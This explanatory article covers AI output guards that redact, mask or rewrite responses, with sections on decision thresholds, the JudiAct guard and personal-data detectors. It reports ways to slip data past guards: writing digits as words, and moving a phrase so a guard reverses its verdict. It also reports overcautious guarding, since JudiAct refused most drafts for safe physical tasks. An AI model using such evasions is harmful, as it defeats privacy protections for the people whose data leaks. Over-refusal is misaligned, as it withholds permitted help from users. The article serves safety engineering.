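# Guards that redact or rewrite AI outputs instead of blocking them

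## What a redaction or rewriting guard is

A guard, also called a guardrail, is software that checks the text going into or coming out of a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The simplest output guards either deliver a response or withhold it. An editing guard can also change the response before the user receives it. A redaction guard removes particular words and leaves the rest alone, while a rewriting guard produces a new version of the response. Both are separate from the model that wrote the text.

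### From question to delivered response

An online shop might use a language model to answer its customers. When a customer asks what happened to an order, the shop's software sends the question and the delivery records to the main model, which writes a *draft response*. Before the customer sees the draft, the software sends it to the guard, which checks it against the shop's *policy*, the written rules on what a response may and may not contain. The guard's output is the *delivered response*.

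Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells this arrangement as part of Bedrock, its service for renting access to language models. According to AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, the guard checks the user's question first. If the question fails, the user gets a prepared message. If it passes, the guard checks the model's answer and then returns it unchanged, masks the sensitive parts, or replaces it with the prepared message. The shop pays for both checks and the model's answer even if the guard blocks that answer.

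A guard may use a list of banned phrases, a second language model acting as judge, or a classifier, which is a model that sorts text into categories. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* describes its classifiers as smaller, automated AI systems that monitor for dangerous requests and harmful outputs. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which has public weights, returns a safe-or-unsafe verdict, the main policy category, a confidence score for that category, and any other categories that apply. An operator can use these details to block a high-confidence cyber-abuse prompt automatically, for example, and send a doubtful one about regulated advice to a human. But the output doesn't identify which words are at fault, so the operator can't use it to decide what to redact.

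Classifiers sometimes miss forbidden text (a false negative) and sometimes flag permitted text (a false positive). Anthropic expected many false positives among biologists using its Fable 5 model, but accepted them because it judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic. Flagged requests went to a less capable model, which answered from scratch rather than editing the first model's output. *Output guardrails* (2024), a design record for the British government's chatbot, GOV.UK Chat, describes a simpler design. The developers chose to check each finished answer with a single call to GPT-4o and to use a single message to tell users when an answer had failed. They singled out the false positive rate as something to monitor once the service was live.

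A blocking guard can discard a whole answer over one bad line because it judges the output as a unit. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) defines a guard as a computable function *F*(*u*, *w*), where *u* is the prompt and *w* is the model's complete output. The function returns 1 to block and 0 to pass. An output with nine useful sentences and one forbidden one is therefore forbidden as a whole, and the function can't pass only the useful part. An editing guard needs a different kind of function, *E*(*u*, *w*) = *w*′, which returns text. It can still pass the output by returning *w* unchanged, or block it by returning a stock apology.

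Amer and colleagues also prove that, if a model can produce any finite string, a guard that blocks everything forbidden and passes everything permitted exists if and only if some algorithm can decide whether an output violates the policy. An algorithm can check an output against a list of banned phrasings, but it generally can't decide whether a program will break a rule about what it does when someone runs it.

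The theorem also rules out a perfect editing guard, one that leaves every permitted response unchanged and never delivers a forbidden one. Anyone with such a guard could turn it into a perfect pass-or-block guard by blocking every response it changed, and the theorem shows that a perfect pass-or-block guard can't exist. The theorem doesn't set a minimum average error rate, so a guard may still be very good in ordinary use. Editing can change how much the customer loses when the guard makes a mistake. If a guard wrongly flags a phone number, redacting removes only that number, while blocking withholds the entire answer.

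### One answer, four outcomes

In the shop example, the main model has found out what happened to the order and written a correct and helpful answer, but it includes another customer's phone number. The number is the *hazard*, the part of the response that could cause harm.

| What the guard does | What the customer receives |
|---|---|
| Passes the draft | Our courier left your order with another customer on your street by mistake. Their number is 555-0142. A replacement will arrive on Thursday, free of charge. |
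| Redacts it | Our courier left your order with another customer on your street by mistake. Their number is [PHONE]. A replacement will arrive on Thursday, free of charge. |
| Rewrites it | Our courier took your order to the wrong address. A replacement will arrive on Thursday, free of charge. |
| Blocks it | Sorry, I can't help with that request. |

*Redaction* means deleting or covering chosen spans (continuous stretches of text) and leaving the rest unchanged. Deleting a phone number without replacing it can leave "Their number is .", which looks like a software fault. *Masking* is redaction that replaces the span with a placeholder, a neutral label such as [PHONE], so the reader can tell that something was removed and roughly what it was. *Rewriting* means generating a new version of the response that keeps what the policy allows.

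The rewritten answer reads better than the redacted one. It also omits that the other customer lives on the same street, which someone could use to find them by going door to door. A guard that looks for phone numbers would not remove that detail. However, redaction leaves the sentence about the replacement unchanged, while a rewriting guard generates it again and could change Thursday to Tuesday.

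Whether a phone number is harmful to output depends on whose it is, which can't be determined from the digits alone. *El extraño caso del hombre cuyo número de teléfono la IA no ...* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) reports on Fernando, a 39-year-old Spanish engineer who began to get messages meant for businesses. An angry customer of an online pharmacy wanted a refund and sent him a screenshot in which Google's Gemini Flash gave Fernando's number as the pharmacy's. Other people wrote or called about laser treatment, a used mountain bike and an order of mangoes. He counted at least eight such contacts between August and October. Where he could trace the source, it was mostly Gemini Flash, and in one case ChatGPT. A guard that masked every phone number would have spared him, but it would also have removed the pharmacy's real number, which people had asked for, whenever the model got it right.

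### Editing in deployed software

Bedrock offers redaction but not rewriting. AWS's *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters* describes a filter for personally identifiable information (PII) that has a Block mode and a Mask mode. Mask mode replaces the data with a label for its type, such as {NAME} or {EMAIL}. AWS suggests blocking for question-answering over public documents and masking for summaries of conversations between customers and service agents. The developer picks an action for each type of data and can set different actions for prompts and responses, so the shop could let customers type in their own phone numbers and still mask any phone number in a response. The filter does not cover everything the model writes. If the model passes a customer's email address to a tool that saves a file, the address goes through unmasked.

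According to AWS's *Options for handling harmful content detected by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails*, masking is available only for sensitive information. When the filter for violent content is triggered, the guard can either block the text or record the detection. An otherwise sound answer with one violent line is therefore blocked entirely or passed through unchanged.

The checks in NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA, are called "rails". NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* says an output rail can filter, edit or block a response before it reaches the user, and in the project's code repository NVIDIA gives removing sensitive data as the example of an alteration. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* explains how to run the toolkit inside the company's OpenShift AI platform.

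The widest choice of actions belongs to Guardrails AI, a software library in which a developer attaches "validators" to a model's output and tells each one what to do on failure. Guardrails AI's *Validator OnFail Actions* runs most of the options on one rude output, "damn you!":

- *Fix* applies a programmed correction and returns "you!".
- *Refrain* returns nothing.
- *Exception* raises an error for the surrounding program to handle.
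- *Noop* returns the text untouched and logs the failure.
- *Reask* sends a language model an automatic note about what was wrong and asks for another attempt.
- *Fix-reask* tries the programmed correction first, checks the result, and asks again only if the check fails.

Another action, filter, drops a single failing field from structured data, and developers can also supply their own function. Of all these, reask is the closest to rewriting. The default is noop, so the guard doesn't edit anything if a developer only adds a validator.

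Guardrails AI's *Use on_fail actions* demonstrates two ways to rewrite an output that fails validation. The fix action replaces the name and email address in a sentence with labels for a person and an email address. The reask demonstration accidentally shows how a guard can remove everything the user wanted. A model is asked to invent a fake person with an email address, and the validator rejects the output even though no real person's privacy is at stake. After one reask, the user receives a reply with placeholders for both the name and the email address, which passes the guard's checks. For more complicated applications, Guardrails AI's *Error and Remediation* advises developers to prefer exceptions to fixes and reasks, because an exception lets the surrounding program choose what happens next.

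Redaction is also common among other makers. LiteLLM, a gateway that routes requests to many models, lists more than fifty guard integrations, and many of them offer to mask, redact or replace text. None of the list's one-line descriptions mentions rewriting a whole answer. Rewriting is easier to find in research systems. In *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* (2025), a guard agent blocks prohibited content but revises responses with repairable faults such as privacy leaks or profanity.

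### Ahead of the cache and the log

A system can still leak when its guard edits perfectly, if another component stores the draft first. The software firm Netresearch had this problem with nr-llm, which connects the website-management system TYPO3 to language models. Its guard can allow a response, redact it, retry, require a human's approval, or deny it. On 18 July, Netresearch's design record, *ADR-085* (2026), placed the guard outermost, as the last component to handle a response before the caller received it, but the firm moved the guard the next day.

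An inner cache, which keeps responses for 24 hours, had been saving the unredacted draft. If a model repeated a secret access key, the caller saw a masked version, but the cache, which other systems might share, held the original. The guard now runs before both layers that store responses, so they receive only redacted text and never receive a denied response. This change also fixed the retry action, which now calls the model again instead of replaying the cached response.

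Traces and logs can also expose the original text. When Bedrock masks a phone number, the diagnostic trace it returns to the shop's application still contains the original digits. AWS says this is by design, so that the application can use the detection in its own logic. AWS also warns in *Create your guardrail* that blocked content appears as plain text in the invocation logs unless the shop turns those logs off. An engineer at the shop may therefore see a number that was hidden from the customer.

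### Models that leave the hazard out themselves

A model can also learn to write the safe partial answer in the first place. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to do this. OpenAI's earlier model, o3, had learned to either comply or refuse depending on the request's apparent intent, and the results were erratic. Asked for the battery, current and wiring needed to ignite a pyrotechnic charge from a distance, o3 gave full calculations when the request read like an engineering exercise but refused when the same request was worded more bluntly.

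Safe-completion training starts with examples of three kinds of reply: a full answer, a high-level answer without operational detail, and a refusal that offers alternatives. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model generates responses and training steers it towards those that score higher. The score is *h* × *s*, where *h* is helpfulness and *s* is compliance with the safety policy, each between 0 and 1. A complete but dangerous answer has *s* = 0 and scores 0. A curt refusal has *s* = 1 but perhaps *h* = 0.1, and scores 0.1. A careful partial answer with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 scores 0.6, so training favours it. A drawback of multiplying is that a very helpful answer with a mild violation, such as *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.7, scores 0.7 and beats the careful partial answer.

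The cleanest evidence comes from two models that differed only in their safety training, one trained on safe completions and the other on refusals. The safe-completion model was safer on "dual-use" prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safe on the rest. Its safe replies to malicious prompts scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a four-point scale. Human reviewers found the safe-completion model more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. Yuan and colleagues also compared GPT-5 with o3 on 620 prompts about biological risk. Of GPT-5's unsafe responses, 14.7% had moderate or high potential for harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's, though those two models differ in much besides safety training. *ALTSTEER* (2026) places this work in a growing line of research on constructive safe replies, some of which steers a model's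 internal activations while it generates text.

All of these methods act on the main model before or while it writes. An editing guard receives a finished draft, so it can respond to what the model wrote. Its operator can also change it without changing the main model. For example, a company that rents a model and can't retrain it can still quickly turn on phone-number masking. AWS automatically updates the models behind its guards and advises customers to keep testing the guards, which is sensible because an update could change what they catch.

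A guard may also be far smaller than the model it corrects, so running it on every response takes little compute. Its small size hardly matters for finding a phone number, but it may matter a good deal for rewriting a page of technical advice, because the guard has to recognise what is dangerous in a text it could not have written.

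## Choosing between passing, editing and blocking

With an editing guard, the online shop can pass, edit or block each draft response. It can choose by comparing the average value of each option. The rule below illustrates this with invented numbers and is not the method of any product or paper.

### A rule with two thresholds

Let *p* be the probability that a draft is hazardous, *H* the harm a hazardous draft does if the user receives it unedited, and *V* the value of the draft's legitimate content. *H* and *V* are in the same units, so if *V* = 1, then *H* = 20 means that the harm is twenty times as large as the value of the answer. Editing costs *c* in computing and delay. It eliminates a share *r* of the hazard (the removal rate) and keeps a share *k* of the legitimate content (the retention rate). Blocking delivers nothing and does no harm, so it counts as 0. The average values are:

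- Pass: *V* − *pH*
- Edit: *kV* − *c* − *p*(1 − *r*)*H*
- Block: 0

Compared with passing, editing avoids harm worth *prH* on average, but it loses legitimate content worth (1 − *k*)*V* and costs *c*. It is the better choice when

*p* > ((1 − *k*)*V* + *c*) / (*rH*).

Compared with blocking, editing delivers content worth *kV* at a cost of *c*, but it lets through harm worth *p*(1 − *r*)*H*. It is the better choice when

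*p* < (*kV* − *c*) / ((1 − *r*)*H*).

Suppose *V* = 1, *r* = 0.8, *k* = 0.7 and *c* = 0.02. For a fairly mild hazard with *H* = 20, the lower threshold is 0.32/16 = 0.02 and the upper threshold is 0.68/4 = 0.17, so editing is best when the probability of a hazard is between 2% and 17%.

| Probability of a hazard | Pass | Edit | Block | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0 | Pass |
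| 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.48 | 0 | Edit |
| 0.10 | −1.00 | 0.28 | 0 | Edit |
| 0.30 | −5.00 | −0.52 | 0 | Block |

Without an editing guard, the shop would pass drafts below 5% and block drafts above it. Editing therefore replaces some passes and some blocks. It helps most at 5%, where passing and blocking are equally good.

If *H* = 1000, editing is best only when the probability of a hazard is between 0.0004 and 0.0034, so the shop should block any draft with more than about a one-in-300 chance of being hazardous. The upper threshold is still 8.5 times the lower one, because *H* divides both, but the range has shrunk from 15 percentage points to 0.3. Better removal would widen it, since raising *r* from 0.8 to 0.99 moves the upper threshold from 0.0034 to 0.068. Raising *k* from 0.7 to 0.99 moves it only to about 0.005. When a leak would be very harmful, the share of the hazard that the guard removes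 matters most.

The rule simplifies in at least two ways. It assumes that removing 80% of a hazard removes 80% of the harm, which may be badly wrong for dangerous instructions if the user can fill in what was removed. It also assumes that blocking costs the shop nothing, although a customer who gets a stock apology may shop elsewhere. If each block costs the shop 0.5, the upper threshold for *H* = 20 rises from 0.17 to 0.295, so editing becomes worthwhile for riskier drafts.

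### Editing has to beat random deletion

For some guards, editing is never the best action at any probability. There is a range in which editing wins only if the lower threshold is below the upper one:

((1 − *k*)*V* + *c*)(1 − *r*) < (*kV* − *c*)*r*.

After multiplying out, the terms containing *kr* cancel, which leaves

*r* + *k* > 1 + *c*/*V*.

If editing carries no penalty of its own, the condition is that *r* + *k* exceeds 1. That is a low bar, because deleting text at random gives a sum of exactly 1. A guard that deletes 30% of the words at random removes about 30% of the hazard and keeps about 70% of the legitimate content. On average, the shop would do just as well to block 30% of drafts at random and pass the rest. A rewriting guard that removes 60% of the hazard but keeps only 35% of the legitimate content has a sum of 0.95, so it does worse than random deletion even though it makes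 every hazardous draft safer.

Statisticians use the same sum to judge medical tests. Youden's J is the share of sick people a test detects plus the share of healthy people it clears, minus 1, and a test with a J of 0 is useless. For an editing guard, the corresponding figure is *r* + *k* − 1. The most that editing can gain over the better of passing and blocking is (*r* + *k* − 1)*V* − *c*, which doesn't depend on *H*. In the example this is 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48, the value in the table at 5%.

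The rates depend on the content as well as the guard. When the shop's guard masks a phone number, it might achieve *k* = 0.95 and *r* = 0.9, because the clue about the street remains. With *H* = 20 and no editing cost, masking would be best for any probability from about 0.3% to 47.5%. The shop could then mask almost any doubtful number with only a rough estimate of the probability. It would need a more careful estimate with a guard that rewrites whole answers and keeps less of them.

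### Getting a usable probability

Doctors have long used a similar pair of thresholds. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* describes how Pauker and Kassirer applied the idea to diagnostic tests. The doctor rules out the disease if its probability is below the lower threshold, starts treatment if it is above the higher one, and orders a test if it is in between. Yao's three-way decision theory covers the general case of accepting, rejecting or deferring. Yao derives both thresholds from the losses each action would cause if the case were good and if it were bad. Putting the shop's values into Yao's formulas gives the same two thresholds as above.

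*CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) uses Yao's theory to build a gate for robots that take instructions through a language model. The gate executes an instruction, asks a question about it or refuses it. Derner set the loss at 20 for executing an unsafe instruction, 4 for refusing a clear one, 2 for asking about an unsafe one and 1 for asking about a clear one. If every instruction is either clear or unsafe, these losses mean the robot should execute an instruction when the probability that it is clear exceeds 18/19 (about 95%), refuse when that probability is below 40%, and ask otherwise. In tests, the gate executed none of the 142 unsafe instructions. Unlike editing, asking gives the robot new information from the person before it acts.

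The gate also needed a finely graded probability. Asking a language model the same question ten times and counting the votes gives a probability, but the votes are often unanimous, and a unanimous vote can't separate a fairly safe instruction from a very safe one. With two of the six model configurations Derner tried, a gate that relied on the vote alone never executed a clear instruction. Derner fixed this by combining the vote with graded scores for ambiguity, infeasibility and risk. According to earlier studies that Derner cites, telling a model the penalty for each error is a poor substitute. In one of them, stating the penalties hardly changed how often models declined to answer.

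Guard models' probabilities are also often too extreme. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (2024) found that Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence. The usual measure is expected calibration error, the average gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right. WildGuard's average error exceeded 10%, even though it was among the better guards in the comparison. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) measured calibration errors of 13.84% for Qwen3Guard and 8.75% for their own guard. They also showed that moving the words "credit card details" within a request could reverse a guard's verdict.

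In the example with *H* = 20, editing is best over a range 15 percentage points wide, hardly more than Qwen3Guard's average error. With *H* = 1000, the range is 0.3 points wide, and even the better guard's average error is almost thirty times as large. Calibration error is an average over all predictions, so a guard might do better or worse within these ranges. Still, an operator shouldn't use a guard's raw confidence as *p* in the rule.

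The operator can instead label a sample of its own drafts and measure how often drafts with a given score are hazardous. This is practical for mild and fairly common hazards. But at a probability of 0.0004, only one draft in 2,500 is hazardous, so the sample would have to be huge. The results also may not carry over to other uses. Derner calibrated the gate on household instructions and left it unchanged for two new robot settings. It did significantly better than simpler methods in all 18 comparisons on household instructions, but in only 9 of 18 in the new settings.

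### Choosing by severity

Many guards edit mild faults and block severe ones. The same rule supports this when a guard is certain that a draft contains a hazard (*p* = 1). With the example's values for the other quantities, passing is then best if *H* is below 0.4, editing is best from 0.4 to 3.4, and blocking is best above 3.4.

The guard agents in *Deep Research with Open-Domain Evaluation and Multi-Stage Guardrails for Safety* give each problem a severity from 1 to 3. At the output stage, the guard blocks the whole report for a level 3 problem, but for levels 1 and 2 it redacts the unsafe content and delivers the rest. If the guard's confidence falls below a threshold, the system asks the user to confirm the decision. The threshold is 0.5 in the standard mode and as high as 0.8 in the strictest one. The output guard missed between 41% and 61% of the unsafe reports, depending on the model,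 so the severity scale made no difference for those reports. It raised false alarms on at most 6% of the safe ones.

*Carolina Guide* (Torkian and Zhou, 2026) describes a chatbot that answers questions about academic policies at the University of South Carolina. One component screens the student's question, another retrieves policy documents, and a third drafts an answer with citations. A guard then checks the draft for course recommendations, speculation, personal information and rules from the wrong campus. It corrects minor violations automatically and rejects answers with major ones.

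Torkian and Zhou don't define "minor" or "major". Elsewhere they write that the guard replaces a draft with a refusal template if it detects a violation, which would leave nothing to correct. Their test doesn't show whether the guard ever corrects drafts, because it counted only refusals. The system correctly refused 12 of 14 unsafe questions and answered 14 of 15 harmless ones. Some of those refusals may have come from the component that screens questions, before any draft existed. One of the two unsafe questions it failed to refuse was about the Aiken campus, and the system answered with rules from the Columbia campus. The guard didn't flag that answer, though it looks like a natural case for a correction.

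### JudiAct, a guard trained to choose

In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a guard called JudiAct to make this choice for requests that combine images and text. In their opening example, a user asks where the elevator is, and the attached photo shows flames and smoke. Directions to the elevator could get the user killed, but a refusal would leave them in a burning building without help. A good answer warns them about the fire and helps them get out another way.

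JudiAct judges requests and also draft answers. For a draft answer, it chooses one of four actions:

- *Allow* publishes the draft unchanged.
- *Warn* calls for a safe revision that keeps the permissible purpose of the draft.
- *Review* means that someone has to verify or clarify something first.
- *Refuse* blocks a draft that supplies prohibited content.

If the main model has already politely refused a harmful request, the right action is *allow*, because the draft is harmless. *Warn* is the editing action, but the main model writes the revision, not JudiAct. The surrounding software sends the draft back to the main model with an instruction to correct unsafe advice, add precautions and keep whatever was useful.

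The training set contains 20,126 labelled cases, made up of 10,281 requests and 9,845 draft answers. Another 59,748 cases have simpler labels taken from existing datasets. About two thirds of the draft answers needed no change, so He and colleagues weighted the training to make each action count equally. They also built sets of cases that differ in one detail. For example, a damaged lifting sling calls for a warning if the user plans to hoist a crate with it, but not if they only want to show it unloaded in a lesson.

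Before choosing an action, JudiAct writes three short notes. One records a fact from the request, image or draft, another states any condition on helping, and the third links a fact to a written safety rule. JudiAct then checks the notes against the original material and picks an action. This took a median of 4.47 seconds on one A800 graphics processor. Every response from the shop would be delayed, including those the guard passes, so the delay is a reason not to use such a guard but doesn't favour one action over another.

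### How well JudiAct picks the action

He and colleagues tested the guards' choices on JudiBench, their benchmark of 2,371 requests and 2,903 draft answers. They scored each action by F1, which is high only if a guard finds most of the cases that call for the action and rarely chooses it wrongly. All the guards received the same rules and definitions of the four actions. The scores for draft answers are in percent and include those of Qwen3-VL-4B, the general model from which they built JudiAct.

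| Model | Allow | Warn | Review | Refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudiAct | 90.34 | 67.67 | 46.32 | 80.50 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 83.88 | 1.06 | 17.86 | 67.13 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 89.11 | 24.32 | 22.15 | 12.73 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 72.13 | 1.06 | 0.00 | 37.47 |
| GuardReasoner-Omni-7B | 43.60 | 19.19 | 0.00 | 38.96 |
| Shieldstral-3B | 69.35 | 4.88 | 1.34 | 3.01 |

Guards trained only to separate safe from unsafe text almost never chose the middle actions, warn and review, correctly. Even the best of them, Llama Guard 4, scored below 25%. JudiAct scored 67.67% on warn and 46.32% on review. Its scores on requests were higher, at 76.23% for warn and 61.25% for review.

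The comparison favours JudiAct, because it had trained on thousands of cases of the same kind and the other guards hadn't. A guard can be good at detecting hazards but unable to tell when to edit. When He and colleagues reduced the choice to proceeding or withholding, the gap narrowed, with JudiAct averaging 87.68% on draft answers and Llama Guard 4 averaging 80.95%. On three public datasets with ordinary safe-or-unsafe labels, JudiAct's mean of 74.63% was slightly below Shieldstral's 76.09%.

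Most of the improvement came from training on the action labels. Qwen3-VL-4B averaged 42.48% across the four actions on draft answers. Training on the labels alone raised that to 69.92%, and the full method, which adds the notes and a second round of training, reached 71.21%. An operator training a guard to choose among these actions could get most of the benefit from a good set of labelled examples.

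Good labels are hard to get, though, because people disagree about when to edit. Two annotators independently labelled each of 27,819 cases and agreed on 85.51% of them. The 4,032 disagreements were very uneven:

| The two annotators chose | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Allow and warn | 36.41% |
| Warn and refuse | 24.45% |
| Allow and review | 17.29% |
| Warn and review | 12.85% |
| Review and refuse | 6.97% |
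| Allow and refuse | 2.03% |

Annotators agreed most often on the labels allow and refuse, and they confused the two in only 82 cases. They agreed less often on warn, the label for cases that called for a warning or revision. Both annotators chose it in 2,974 cases and only one did in another 2,972, so they agreed in about half of the cases where at least one chose it.

Some of these disagreements probably matter little. Near the lower threshold in the decision rule, passing and editing are worth almost the same, so a shop loses little by choosing the wrong one. Disagreements over whether to warn or refuse look more serious, because one annotator thought safe help was possible and the other thought the rules prohibited it. He and colleagues had three other annotators vote on disputed cases, which gives the guard a single label to learn from but doesn't make the boundary clearer.

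### What users received

He and colleagues also measured whether JudiAct's choices improved the final responses. They used Qwen3-VL-4B as the main model and ran its drafts through JudiAct. If JudiAct chose "warn", the main model revised the draft once. If it chose "review" or "refuse", the user received a fixed message instead. Across nine public benchmarks, the mean score rose from 72.33 without a guard to 78.35 with JudiAct.

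| Benchmark | No guard | JudiAct | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLSBench | 58.55 | 72.16 | +13.61 |
| MM-SafetyBench | 59.22 | 70.36 | +11.14 |
| HarmBench | 85.94 | 99.06 | +13.12 |
| SORRY-Bench | 80.45 | 89.09 | +8.64 |
| MSTS | 98.21 | 99.18 | +0.97 |
| MM-SafetyBench++ | 78.33 | 82.80 | +4.47 |
| SIUO | 47.31 | 46.71 | −0.60 |
| XSTest | 85.70 | 84.20 | −1.50 |
| MSSBench | 57.25 | 61.59 | +4.34 |

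The first five benchmarks in the table measure how well a system avoids harmful answers, so a guard can do well on them just by refusing. They account for almost 90% of the total gain. The other four also give credit for useful answers, and the mean score on those four rose only from 67.15 to 68.82.

JudiAct did worse than no guard on SIUO and XSTest. SIUO pairs images and questions that look harmless separately but are risky together, and an answer must be both safe and effective to count. JudiAct sent 15.37% of the SIUO drafts for revision and withheld another 19.76%, but the overall score fell slightly. On XSTest, which includes safe requests that sound dangerous, correct handling of those requests fell from 96.4% to 92.4%, while correct handling of the unsafe requests rose only from 75% to 76%.

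The loss was much larger in the part of MSSBench about physical tasks in homes and workshops. JudiAct raised correct handling of unsafe tasks from 5.53% to 83.95%, but lowered correct handling of safe ones from 97.63% to 36.58%. It behaved much like an overcautious blocking guard, refusing 55.26% of the drafts for safe tasks and sending only 4.21% for revision.

He and colleagues don't separate the effect of revising from that of refusing. They report the mix of actions only for SIUO and the physical tasks in MSSBench, and they don't give scores for the revised drafts before and after revision. Their results for GuardReasoner-Omni-7B, which could only allow or refuse, suggest that revising may have added little to the overall mean. That guard reached 77.40, less than a point below JudiAct, and the difference wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. But on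 the four benchmarks that reward useful answers, it averaged only 61.53, below both JudiAct's 68.82 and the unguarded model.

JudiAct did slightly better overall when it judged the request before the main model wrote anything. There is then no draft to edit, and a "warn" verdict instructs the main model to give a limited answer with precautions. The mean was 78.89, and JudiAct handled 68.95% of the safe physical tasks correctly instead of 36.58%. To measure what revision contributes, He and colleagues could run the same drafts through JudiAct twice more, once publishing every draft marked "warn" unchanged and once refusing them all.

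## Finding and removing specific spans

A redaction guard finds the spans that break the policy, then deletes or replaces them. Finding them is usually harder. In the shop's draft, the guard has to recognise 555-0142 as a phone number, although the same digits could be part of an order number.

### Patterns and checksums

The simplest tool is a *regular expression*, a pattern that describes the text to look for. One for US social security numbers matches three digits, a hyphen, two digits, another hyphen and four digits. Some access keys are also easy to recognise because their issuer starts each one with the same few letters.

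Payment card numbers contain a check digit, which software can test with the Luhn algorithm. Starting from the right, the software doubles every second digit, subtracts 9 from any result above 9, and adds everything up. A valid number gives a multiple of 10. In the test number 4111 1111 1111 1111, the eight doubled digits come to 22 and the other eight to 8, so the total is 30 and the number passes. About one in ten random 16-digit strings also passes, so a guard that masks only strings that pass would leave about 90% of 16-digit order numbers unmasked.

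A detector that requires a valid checksum would also leave alone a card number that the main model had partly starred out. *Broad and Efficient PII Detection with Unified Labels* (Hsu and Berlin, 2026) describes a Cisco detector that flags anything the text presents as a card number, whether or not the checksum is valid. It leaves checksums to later software, partly because the rules for identifiers differ between countries and change over time.

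Many identifiers have no checksum, so pattern-matching tools often also look for nearby words such as "call" or "passport". Hsu and Berlin relabelled AI4Privacy, a public dataset of invented personal data. Its original labels mark a passport number in "Don't forget to bring your YV9022888!", although nothing in the sentence mentions a passport. For five types of identifier, including passport and card numbers, 59% to 86% of the marked examples were marked only by the original labels. Of the examples marked only by those labels, just 0.24% contained a word that named the type. A detector can therefore score well under one set of labels and badly under another.

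### Named-entity recognition

Names and places have no fixed format. *Named-entity recognition* (NER) models learn to find them from text in which they are already marked. Microsoft Presidio, an open-source tool for hiding personal data, uses patterns for structured data such as card numbers and, by default, an NER model from the spaCy software library for names and places.

In *Mind the Gap*, Zafar and Nowaczyk (2026) compared Presidio with spaCy alone and with Qwen2.5-3B, a small language model prompted to list the personal data in a text. They filled templates with invented details to make 100 tidy texts and 560 messy ones, which had typos, abbreviations, missing punctuation or mixed languages. The table gives recall, the percentage of spans each tool found.

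| Type of data | Presidio, tidy | Presidio, messy | Qwen, tidy | Qwen, messy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social security number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 92.2 |
| IP address | 100 | 100 | 100 | 86.3 |
| Person | 96.7 | 95.1 | 73.3 | 77.7 |
| Phone number | 80.0 | 76.3 | 100 | 100 |
| Card number | 90.0 | 70.0 | 100 | 54.3 |
| Location | 72.5 | 45.7 | 93.8 | 47.1 |

Patterns worked well on messy text when the identifier itself kept its usual format. Locations were much harder to find, though some of the towns had computer-generated names, such as Salaston and Kellieborough, and real ones might be easier. spaCy alone scored exactly the same on people and locations as Presidio, which relies on spaCy to find both.

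Qwen's low score on card numbers overstates the risk. Qwen found many of them but labelled them as social security numbers, and a guard that masks both types would still have hidden them. But the scores are too generous to partial matches, because Zafar and Nowaczyk counted a span as found if the prediction overlapped it at all, and hiding half a phone number may not protect anyone. Qwen also returned unreadable output for 14 of the messy texts, so an operator using such a model has to decide what the guard does when it gets no usable list.

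### Models that label every token

Developers can also convert a language model into a detector that labels text instead of continuing it. OpenAI released one called Privacy Filter on 22 April 2026, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). Anyone can download its weights and run it on a laptop.

*Model Card for OpenAI Privacy Filter* (de Bourcy, Ghalebikesabi et al., 2026) describes a model that gives every token (a word or piece of a word) a score for each of 33 labels. One label means there is nothing to redact. The other 32 cover eight categories, such as private phone numbers and passwords, with four labels each: the beginning, inside or end of a span, or a span of a single token. Picking the best label for each token separately could leave the middle of a phone number unmasked, so the software scores whole sequences of labels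 and picks the best one that forms complete spans. An operator can adjust this scoring to hide more or less text.

Privacy Filter found 98% of the personal tokens in PII-Masking-300k, an earlier version of the AI4Privacy data, and 94% of the tokens it marked were correct. In computer code, it found 96.5% of the tokens in passwords and keys, but about a quarter of what it marked was not a password or key.

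Its recall depended heavily on the wording around the data. De Bourcy and colleagues wrote short English examples in which a clue such as "my home landline number" came before the data, came after it, or was missing.

| Type of data | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone number | 91.9% | 57.4% | 31.8% |
| Address | 41.4% | 36.8% | 21.4% |
| Email address | 100% | 97.4% | 96.2% |
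| All eight categories | 86.3% | 70.5% | 58.4% |

The shop's draft, with "Their number is 555-0142", is the easy case. A column of bare numbers would be much harder, although Hsu and Berlin's detector is meant to leave many bare numbers unmarked. Recall also fell when a text gave the clue early and the number much later. Unusual formats caused misses too. Privacy Filter found 67.4% of the data when digits appeared as words and 63.1% when extra spaces broke it up. A user who wants to get a number past the guard could ask the main model to write the digits as words.

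Outside tests were less favourable than OpenAI's main results. Uppala (2026), in *OpenAI Privacy Filter*, ran the model on 32 benchmarks and counted a span as correct only if its start and end both matched exactly. Recall on the personal-data benchmarks ranged from 49% to 85%. Emails and phone numbers were the easiest types to find, and names and addresses were the hardest. On a set of medical questions, only 32% of the marked spans counted as correct, but that dataset treats only the questioner's own details as personal, so many of the supposed errors may have been other people's names, which a guard should usually hide.

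*REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026) tested five detectors on 1,000 synthetic records in 25 languages. The records covered 51 types of data, and the most sensitive group included health, religion and criminal offences. GLiNER, in the table below, is an open model that searches for the categories its user names.

| Detector | Overall F1 | Recall on the most sensitive data |
|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 19.5% | 7% |
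| GLiNER | 32.0% | 42% |
| Privacy Filter | 51.2% | 57% |
| GPT-4.1 | 59.7% | 74% |
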